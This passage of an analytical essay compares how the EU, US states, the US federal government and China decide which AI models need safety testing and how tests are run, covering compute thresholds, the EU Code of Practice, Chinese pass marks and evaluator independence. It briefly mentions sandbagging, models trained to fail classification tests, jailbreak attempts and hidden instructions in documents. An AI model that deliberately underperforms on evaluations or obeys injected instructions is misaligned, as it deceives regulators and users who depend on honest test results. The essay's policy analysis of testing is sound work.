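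The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking. The threshold sensibly spares small firms that adapt a model for customer service, but it is a poor measure of danger because removing a safeguard can take much less training than adding an ability. The Commission could still apply the broader test of whether a modification significantly changes systemic risk, though it would first have to learn of the modification.

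### The American threshold

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, set the threshold ten times higher. They define a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three single out "large" developers, which had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The Illinois law and New York's amended law both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and Illinois places heavier duties on the large developers.

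The revenue test spares small companies, but it measures the developer's size rather than any property of the model. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue yet could train a very dangerous model and still escape the heavier duties.

Neither the EU nor these states lowered their compute thresholds in the legislation of summer 2026, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now wants the American figure reduced. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that federal law cover developers that have models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year.

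David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower figure. In October 2026 he wrote that a draft federal bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The following month he put the leading models at roughly 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and warned of the cost to smaller developers (reported in EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). His concern is reasonable for a threshold based on compute alone, but it applies much less to Anthropic's published framework, because few start-ups would meet either of its financial conditions.

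### The same ability for less compute

Compute is useful for classification only if it tracks what models can do, and that relationship changes quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold each year.

At that rate, a developer could match the model in the example with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold, after four months, and with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> after a year. A model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations could be matched with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> after about 15 months. Sixfold is an average across many models and abilities, and companies without the latest techniques will lag behind it. But even a threefold yearly gain would bring the example below the threshold within about seven months.

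In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user replied that the largest Claude models could still have used more. Sacks's figure of 10<sup>27</sup> may therefore be right for some models, but a model does not need that much compute to be among the most capable.

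According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a rule relying only on a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models. He said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had already fallen outside regulation for this reason. He also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to burden rivals, although a company of Anthropic's size can also afford compliance more easily than most.

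### How many models will pass the thresholds

Better algorithms let some capable models stay under a fixed compute threshold, but growing investment pushes many others over it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed such thresholds by the end of 2028. It projects the total compute that developers will use for training and divides it among larger and smaller models according to past patterns. Its 90% ranges are 103 to 306 models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations and 45 to 148 above 10<sup>26</sup>.

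The law firm Crowell & Moring cites similar projections in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models exceed 10<sup>26</sup> operations today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to treat the forecasts for 10<sup>26</sup> with some caution. Developers usually keep their training compute secret, so forecasters rely largely on outside estimates, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high. If estimates for other companies are also too high, fewer models will exceed the threshold than forecast. But one unusually efficient developer is weak evidence about the rest of the industry, and a lower count would not mean that fewer models are dangerous.

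Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the industry, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast for this rule was only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could manage that number much more easily, but the rule would drop an older model once a competitor had trained a much larger one, even if the older model could still help someone make a biological weapon.

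The EU's definition has the same difficulty. The European Commission expects the level of "high-impact capabilities" to change as the most advanced models improve. If the class is meant to watch the few models at the frontier, whose abilities are least understood, the compute threshold should rise as training runs grow. But the threshold should fall as algorithms improve if the class is meant to catch every model that can do a particular kind of harm. Sacks and Anthropic disagree partly because Sacks has the first purpose in mind and Anthropic the second. The second is more natural for a product-safety law, since an infusion pump that gives wrong doses does not become acceptable when a more advanced pump appears.

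### Measuring capability directly

A rule based on capability would not be affected by changes in how much compute a model needs. The law could cover any model that reaches a set score on tests of, say, finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's framework suggests that such a threshold may become appropriate as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. The European Commission has said it may take benchmarks into account when deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

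The main difficulty is that a developer can forecast a model's score from smaller models but cannot measure it until the model is finished. By then the developer has spent the money to train it and may have announced a release date.

The result also depends heavily on how the tester runs the test. A model may fail a programming task when it has to answer at once and succeed when it has an hour and can run its own code. A provider that wanted to stay out of the class could test the model under poor conditions or train it to do badly on that kind of task.

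Even honest evaluators are finding models harder to test. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A legal threshold based on a test of these capabilities could quickly become obsolete, because once every new model passes the test, it no longer distinguishes between them.

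*Pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training, is available earlier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies use limits based partly on loss to control the pace of development, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response. Loss could also serve as an entry rule for a legal class because a developer can calculate it before the model is finished, though neither Pachocki nor Kaplan proposed this.

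However, Kaplan points out that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, during which a model learns much of its skill at science and programming. He also considers the measure easy to game and warns that a limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. An entry rule would create the same incentive, because a company could stop the first stage of training just short of the threshold and make up the difference with reinforcement learning.

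### Users and designation

The number of users a model has indicates how far harm could spread. A less capable model that gives wrong medical advice to 50 million people may do more damage than a far more capable one with a few hundred customers. Recital 111, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, allows thresholds to take account of the number of people a model may affect.

The number of users is hard to determine, though. If a software firm builds a chatbot on someone else's model and sells it to 200 hospitals, the model's developer may count only one customer. Nobody has to register to run an open-weight model on their own computer, so its provider may not know of any users. And a provider that keeps a register could stay below a threshold by selling through resellers.

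In the final Act, user numbers do not bring a model into the class automatically, as they could have contributed to doing in the November 2023 draft. They are among the seven criteria in Annex XIII that the Commission must consider when it designates a model. The annex, which a law firm reproduces in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, covers:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
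- training compute, which the Commission can also gauge from the cost, duration or energy use of the training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including how independently the model works and which tools it can use;
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
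- the number of registered end users.

The annex does not assign weights to these criteria or set a minimum for most of them. The Commission must judge whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

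Designation can cover a model that no numerical rule covers, including a distilled model or one with an unusually efficient design. A provider cannot plan around it as easily as around a published number. But it is also less predictable for honest companies, and it gives officials discretion that a well-connected provider might try to influence. It is slow because the regulator first has to notice the model and gather evidence, much of which only the provider holds. A model may have been on sale for months by then, and if its weights are public, people will already have copies.

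### Compute first, capability tests second

The usual argument for a compute threshold is that it works as a first filter, which only has to identify the models worth examining. The developer has the figure, or a good estimate of it, before training begins. Large training runs also leave traces in chip purchases, cloud invoices and electricity bills, so a regulator can check a suspicious claim without access to the model. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers a criterion that includes it the most suitable approach at present.

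With two stages, the developer in the earlier example would notify the regulator of its planned 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations before starting training. Near the end of training, it would run a short set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and an outside evaluator would repeat some of them. If the model was weak in all of these capabilities, the developer would have no further duties unless it later improved the model. If the model did well, it would enter the high-risk class and go through the full assessment before release.

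It is sensible to set the first-stage threshold low, because a dangerous model that stays below it may reach the public without any outside check, while the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to submit a notification and do some testing. The second stage can then be used to determine who bears the heavier duties.

The EU's procedure has some of these features, since a provider can use benchmark results to argue that its model doesn't belong in the class. But the provider carries the full duties until the Commission agrees, so a low threshold is expensive for companies with ordinary models. In its consultation, the Australian government asked about compute thresholds and expert advice as alternatives, although the two could work together in the same way.

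A threshold used as a first filter must still fall as algorithms improve. If the sixfold yearly gain continued, a threshold that began at 10<sup>25</sup> would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> after one year and 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> after two to keep catching models with the same abilities. After about two and a half years it would reach 10<sup>23</sup>, the point at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The filter would then exclude hardly any general-purpose models, and the sorting would depend almost entirely on the capability tests.

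## What the tests would measure and who would run them

A provider whose model is classed as high-risk has to know what the model must do to pass the tests. The obvious starting point is the AI Act's seven requirements for high-risk systems, but legislators wrote them for products with a stated purpose and dropped the 2022 plan for the Commission to adapt them to general-purpose systems.

### What an assessor can check on the model alone

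An assessor could still apply parts of the list to a bare model.

| Requirement | What the model and its provider can show | What depends on the product and its use |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Whether the provider has a procedure and follows it | Who could suffer harm, and how badly |
| Data governance | Where the training data came from, and what private details it contains | Whether the data suits the people the product will serve |
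| Technical documentation | Whether the documents are complete and match the model | Filters, standing instructions and connected databases |
| Record-keeping | Almost nothing, because a bare model keeps no logs | What the product records, and for how long |
| Information for deployers | Known failures and test results | Instructions for a particular ward, bank or school |
| Human oversight | Whether the model stops when a person tells it to | Whether anyone has the time and knowledge to check its work |
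| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Error rates on chosen tasks, resistance to tricks, protection of the weights | How many errors are tolerable, and attacks through the product's own connections |

Most of this is inspection. The assessor reads the provider's documents, interviews its staff and looks for contradictions. Only the last row, and a small part of the row above it, requires conformance tests, in which someone runs the model and measures its outputs.

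A tester can measure how accurate a bare model is but cannot say whether that is good enough without knowing the product it will be used in. Suppose a tester puts 1,000 questions about drug doses to the model and finds 20 wrong answers, an error rate of 2%. That might be tolerable on a ward where a pharmacist checks every prescription, but it would be far too high for patients dosing themselves at home.

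Robustness is easier to test. If the model gives the right dose when the question is spelled correctly and a different dose when it contains a typo, that is a fault in any product that uses the model. Testers can also look for ways to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, and security engineers can check how well the provider protects the weights from theft. But some attacks come through the product, such as a hidden instruction in a document that the chatbot opens, and testers have to test the product itself to find them.

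An assessor can check only part of a provider's data governance without knowing the product. They can search the training data for private details, but the Act also requires data that is representative for the system's intended purpose. A shortage of text about children's medicine, for example, is a serious defect in a model for a children's ward but hardly matters in one for a bank.

### The missing standards

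The high-risk rules were delayed partly because harmonised standards arrived late. Even a complete set would only partly help with general-purpose models, because it too would be written for products with a stated purpose.

The Act also provides for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, and lets providers rely on a code of practice until one is published. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the code an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance and lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

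Signing the Code gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this benefit a "presumption of conformity", which slightly overstates it, because the Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. A company may lawfully refuse to sign, as Meta announced it would, but it must then satisfy the regulator another way.

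The Code also differs from a product standard in that it sets many deadlines and procedures but no permitted error rate. Where a pump standard might give a figure, the Code usually requires methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of research, beyond what most providers accept as best practice. This requirement goes out of date more slowly than a number would, but a provider can't tell in advance whether the regulator will consider its methods good enough.

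### The EU's Code of Practice, step by step

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out how the provider of a systemic-risk model can meet its testing duties. It would apply to the 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example if the model's provider had signed it.

The provider first writes a framework that explains how it will judge whether any of its models is safe enough. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

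Next the provider identifies the risks. It must always examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- help with large-scale cyber-attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples include discrimination, breaches of privacy and sexual images of children. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. An invented dose in a discharge letter would probably not qualify, because much weaker models make the same mistake. The tests may therefore not cover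 the harm that a hospital has most reason to worry about.

For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could happen and sets *risk tiers*, which are levels of capability that a test can measure. At least one tier must be above the model's current capabilities. The framework must state the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

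Suppose the scenario is that an amateur uses the model to make a biological weapon. The provider might define a tier as the point at which the model lets people with an undergraduate degree in biology plan laboratory work about as well as specialists. It could then run an *uplift study*, in which two groups of volunteers attempt a harmless task that needs similar skills, one group with the model and the other with an ordinary search engine. The difference between their results estimates how much the model helps.

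Several rules are meant to prevent the provider from running a weak test. The testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and give it the tools that customers are likely to give it. They need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. They must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms, known as *sandbagging*. They also test the safeguards by trying to get round them with cunning prompts or by retraining the model. For most risks and methods, the chapter treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum.

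The provider then estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. It may express the result in figures, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". It compares the estimate with its risk tiers and leaves a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that may fail. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or keep the model off the market.

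Finally, the provider sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that would no longer be true. The report includes all the relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The random samples let an official read what the model wrote and check whether the scoring was sensible.

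The report is due by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office believes a provider is acting in good faith, the provider may send the full version up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim report with its main justification without delay. The office does not have to approve the report, and the chapter sets no waiting period for officials to read it before the model is released. In this respect the procedure is more like the declaration a low-risk product's maker signs for itself than a notified body's examination of a pump.

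The larger weakness is that each provider decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET makes this criticism too, but adds that a provider that has written down its risk tiers in advance cannot adjust them to suit a release. That protection is limited, because a provider may update its framework as long as it records what it changed and why. A company under commercial pressure could therefore raise a tier and give a plausible reason. The AI Office would see the change, but the public might not, because providers have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

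Even so, the Code goes well beyond what companies were doing when it appeared. CSET cited assessments from the time that found almost no provider had defined how much risk it would accept.

### China's question banks and pass marks

China's current national standard sets numerical criteria, which the EU's Code avoids. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly concerns services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which need a safety assessment before launch. Chinese authorities use the standard in registering and testing these services.

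The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, including violence, pornography and incitement to overthrow the socialist system. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are harms to individuals, including defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety needs, such as those that provide medical information.

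An assessor builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and every language and medium the service supports. Each political or discrimination risk needs at least 50 questions, and every other risk needs at least 20. The assessor then puts a random sample of the questions to the model and marks each answer as acceptable or not. Two more banks test whether the model refuses the right questions.

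| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, marked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Harmful content, marked by software | The same 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90%, as above |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

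With the smallest samples the standard permits, a model can pass with 100 harmful answers out of 1,000. It must refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 15 of the 300 it should answer. The requirement that at least 90% of answers not be harmful is in the main text of the standard, but the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an annex labeled "for reference".

The limit on needless refusals is the best idea in the scheme. A model that refused every question would get perfect scores for harmless content and for refusing what it should, but it would be useless, and it would fail the test for needless refusals. The questions for that test must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious beliefs, as well as gender and health, where a cautious company would be most tempted to make its model say nothing. The test for a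 specialised model may leave out subjects that the model doesn't deal with, but the assessor must then add them to the questions it should refuse.

The 90% applies to the model's answers before filtering. A chatbot built on the model may therefore let through much less than the test suggests, if its filters work. Testing unfiltered answers suits a rule about models, since a customer who buys access to the model may not install the same filters.

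The pass mark is flawed because it averages over all the risks and counts every bad answer the same. If a risk has 50 of the 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could answer all 25 badly, do equally badly on two more risks of that size, and still pass if it did well on the rest. An insulting generalisation about people from one province also counts as much as an incitement to violence. A regulator that wanted to use the method for product safety would need a separate pass mark for each kind of harm, and a far stricter one for wrong doses than for rudeness.

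The annex prescribes the size and coverage of the question banks and requires monthly updates, but it contains no common set of questions for all models. The standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve their models during training. If those questions reappear in the assessment, the score will partly measure how well the model has learned the test. The drafting organisations included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud business, which had valuable knowledge of what is feasible but also an interest in a test their models could pass.

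In a note opening its English translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. That doubt applies to any scheme with detailed tests. But a developer and an official using the Chinese numbers will at least agree on whether a model has passed, which the European procedure cannot guarantee.

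The two schemes also measure different things. The Chinese tests check whether the model will produce forbidden or offensive content in reply to a single question. The European evaluations measure what a determined person could achieve with the model over days or weeks, using tools. A model could do very well on the Chinese tests and still greatly help a skilled hacker, whose individual requests might all look innocent. A separate question is how much confidence a pass of either kind deserves, including how far a sample of a few hundred questions can be trusted.

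### Tests by the provider

In both schemes the provider can do most of the testing itself. It has the model months before anyone else, so it can start testing while there is still time to make changes. It also knows how its engineers trained the model and can examine the internal calculations as well as the answers. Testing by the provider costs the state very little and doesn't require sharing confidential information outside the company.

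The drawback is that the company loses money if the model fails, and its own employees decide whether the model passes. They can get a convenient result without falsifying anything. A team that stops looking for dangerous abilities after two weeks, when a third week would have revealed one, can truthfully report that it found nothing.

The EU's Code tries to give risk oversight some independence within the company. One way to comply is to put a senior executive who does not also run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk management, with an internal audit function to check the work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) found that the rule on dividing responsibilities needed more clarification than the neighbouring rules on resources and culture, and offered providers a checklist. Separate reporting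 lines make it harder for the head of product to suppress a bad result, but the company still employs the risk executive.

Evidence from before the Code took effect suggests that companies left to themselves test selectively. CSET quoted a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Many of the reported tests also seemed to lack validity.

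### Tests by private evaluators

For riskier medical devices, a notified body carries out an independent check. Under the Code of Practice, a provider must test its own model and normally bring in independent outside evaluators too, but these evaluators need no official accreditation, and the provider chooses them.

The European Commission's chapter instead requires evaluators to have expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and proper protection for confidential information. They must also be independent of the provider in their finances and management. But this definition sets no numerical limit on the share of income an evaluator may earn from one client, and a small firm that hopes to test a provider's next model has a reason to stay on good terms with that provider.

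Under the rules, outside evaluators should have adequate access, information and time, on the same principles as the provider's own teams. Their access can include the model's intermediate reasoning, its internal calculations and a version with few safeguards. The provider may not store or analyse what the evaluators type without their permission, because it could use their questions to train the next version to answer them well.

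The need for secrecy is a reason to limit outside access. An unreleased model is among the most valuable things a company owns, and the company especially wants to prevent the theft of a version without safeguards. Each outside organisation with access adds another way for the model or its secrets to leak. The chapter therefore lets providers require background checks for outsiders who could obtain the weights. Evaluators can do much of their work without the weights, by sending questions to a model that stays on the provider's computers.

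The weak point is the supply of qualified evaluators. If a provider searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified, it may go ahead without an outside evaluation. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A call of that length followed by a 20-day evaluation takes about eight weeks, so a company that doesn't start searching until training is complete will be under strong pressure to skip the evaluation. The exception makes some sense, since a shortage of evaluators is not the provider's fault. But the outside check is then most likely to be missing for new and unusual risks, on which few people have expertise.

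A provider can also skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from trivial differences, and must raise no new scenarios of harm. This is a reasonable way to avoid testing near-copies, but the reference model may never have gone through the full assessment. Any model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference if the provider knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

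Accreditation would help with some of these problems. An official body could check evaluators' competence and finances once, instead of leaving each provider to do so, and could assign evaluators to models so that companies no longer choose their own. Paying evaluators from a fund that all providers contribute to would also make their next contract depend less on a favourable report, but neither step would increase the number of experts.

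### Tests by a government body

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to test models itself. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, on the technology site The Next Web, that the Commission's powers include evaluating models before release and restricting access to the market. Gao (2026), writing in a Chinese business newspaper, traces the power of evaluation in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* to Article 92 of the Act, which lets the AI Office demand access to a model when it needs to. This removes the main obstacle for outside testers, who otherwise see only what the company agrees to show them.

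The unit responsible has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, when they expected only 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties. In September 2026, the Czech site AI Founders reported in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* that eight think tanks had called for an increase to 160 by 2030. The site expected officials to act mainly on complaints until then.

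By a rough calculation, 36 staff could evaluate about 11 models a year. This assumes that a full evaluation takes three testers for each of the four compulsory risks and lasts 20 working days, which comes to 240 person-days. If all 36 did nothing else for 220 days a year, they could evaluate 33 models, but they also have to read providers' reports, deal with notifications and follow up incidents, so a third of their time is a more realistic allowance. Eleven evaluations would cover most of the year's leading models once, with no time left for retesting updates. They would not cover every model above 10<sup>25</sup> operations if the forecasts of more than 100 by the end of 2028 are right. The Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, which would increase the number evaluated, though the experts would come from the same small pool that providers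 draw on.

Money alone may not solve the staffing problem. The chairs pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, hiring quickly and paying far more than is usual in government. They thought the Commission would have to change its recruitment rules to compete.

Another advantage of a government body over private testers is that it can use secret information. A realistic test of whether a model helps to design a weapon needs answers that nobody should publish, so private evaluators often have to use substitute tasks, which the EU's Code allows. The United States has gone furthest in keeping the test itself secret.

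### The American pre-release framework

The US government's testing of AI models began as a voluntary arrangement. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates advanced models before release, and Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2026 Google and Microsoft also agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

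On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that added a second channel, a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities under the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials, according to the law firms Ropes & Gray (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026) and Cooley (*AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, 2026). A developer can ask whether a model it is working on would qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to trusted partners. The arrangement includes protections for confidential information and intellectual property.

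The American order allows at most 30 calendar days, or about 21 or 22 working days. That is slightly more than the 20 working days that the EU's Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations, but the EU figure is a minimum. The order's benchmark also covers only hacking, so it would not detect a model that helps with biological weapons or one that invents drug doses.

Secrecy makes the test harder to cheat, because a company cannot train its model on questions it has never seen. It also makes the result harder to dispute. A developer that fails the NSA's benchmark cannot repeat the test in its own laboratory, as a pump maker can after a failed measurement. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers may learn little about how the government evaluated their models, that the order sets no deadline for a reply, and that companies have limited means to challenge a designation.

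The order says it creates no compulsory licence. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public use until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to do so. The administration cleared a broad release on about 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, sets out these events and concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only.

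That conclusion persuasively describes how companies must now see their choices, because a developer that declines to take part has seen what happened to a competitor. The evidence does not show that the government has a settled rule for withholding approval, which is part of the complaint. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for the framework. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and refused to publish it. Conner wrote in the legal publication Lawfare in October (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) that nobody outside could tell which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

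The last of these uncertainties matters to the EU because if an American developer promised the US government not to show an unreleased model to other governments, it could not give the AI Office early access. The Commission could still block the model from the European market, but its testers would start later than American testers.

Testers who are independent of the company can also be subject to political influence. Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article as well, warns that a president could delay one company's model and approve a rival's, or give political allies early access. The James Madison Institute, which has very different politics, raises much the same concern about any compulsory review and would rather keep to voluntary tests by CAISI. PYMNTS quotes a more practical criticism from Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, who said that the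 government had not hired the experts it needed and was running an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

A published pass mark, a deadline and a right of appeal would each address much of this. The government could publish the kinds of ability it tests and the score that triggers a restriction while keeping its questions secret. Examiners for medical qualifications do the same, publishing the syllabus and the pass mark but not the questions.

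None of the three testers is adequate alone. The provider has to run the full set of tests because it can run them earliest and has the best access. Outside evaluators, preferably not chosen by the provider, can repeat the tests where a mistake would be most dangerous. A government institute is best placed to run tests that depend on secret knowledge and to repeat a random selection of the others, so that a provider never knows which results officials will check. This division would also suit a unit of 36 people far better than a duty to examine every model.

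### When a model needs testing again

A test result describes one version of a model under particular conditions, and providers constantly change both. A full assessment after every correction would not be finished before the next correction. But if new assessments were too rare, a provider could pass with a cautious version and then sell a less cautious one.

The Chinese standard requires a new in-house assessment after "important" updates but does not define the word. Under the EU's more specific Code, providers run lighter tests, often automated, at points they set in advance, for example after a certain amount of further training or before they give more people access. They must repeat the full assessment if something seriously undermines their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment before the changed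 version goes on sale. A provider must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

A little fine-tuning can remove a safeguard, so the amount of compute used in further training is a poor trigger for a new test. A short set of tests on dangerous abilities and refusals, run automatically on every new version, would catch many such changes within hours.

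New tools can matter more than new training. If a provider lets its chatbot browse the web, run programs and send emails, the weights and training compute stay the same, but a model that could previously only describe how to break into a computer may now be able to try. Letting the model work on each answer for an hour instead of a minute may also make it more capable without retraining. The European Commission's chapter lists both extra tools and extra computing time as possible grounds for a new assessment, and a regulator could reasonably require one whenever a model gains the ability to act outside the conversation.

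A model sometimes needs retesting even though nobody has changed it. Researchers may find a better way to draw out its abilities, or a trick that defeats its safeguards, so that the old result no longer describes what a user can do with it. Serious incidents and near misses can also make retesting necessary, including those involving a similar model from another company.

Gradual change is harder to catch. A provider may ignore a small increase in ability when it compares a new version with a reference model that has already passed. If each version then became the reference for the next, ten small increases could add up to a large one without a full assessment. The remedy is to compare every version with the last one that was fully assessed, and to repeat the full assessment once the total difference passes a fixed limit.

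A new product raises a different problem, because the provider may not know about it. The Code requires providers to reassess a model if its use or its place in other products changes materially, but they can respond only to the uses they hear about. A software firm that turns the model into a chatbot for discharge letters should therefore test the finished chatbot for wrong doses, using the kinds of letters found in practice and a pass mark suited to a ward. It can take the results on weapons and hacking from the model's provider, unless it has added tools or removed safeguards that those results depended on.

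## What a passed test can and cannot show

Suppose a provider asks its chatbot 10,000 questions about drug doses before release, and every answer is correct. The chatbot could still give many wrong doses once it is on sale, even though few regulators would ask for more evidence.

### Ten thousand clean tests

Let p be the chance that the chatbot gets a question wrong. The chance of a right answer is then 1 − p, and the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, provided that the questions are independent of one another. A long clean run is unlikely if p is high. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have produced the clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out satisfies

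(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean tests, the failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000. If the model produces a billion outputs a day, up to 300,000 of them could be failures. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show which.

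| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures a day at a billion outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The first row shows the smallest sample in the Chinese refusal tests, so even a perfect score there would not rule out a failure rate of 1%.

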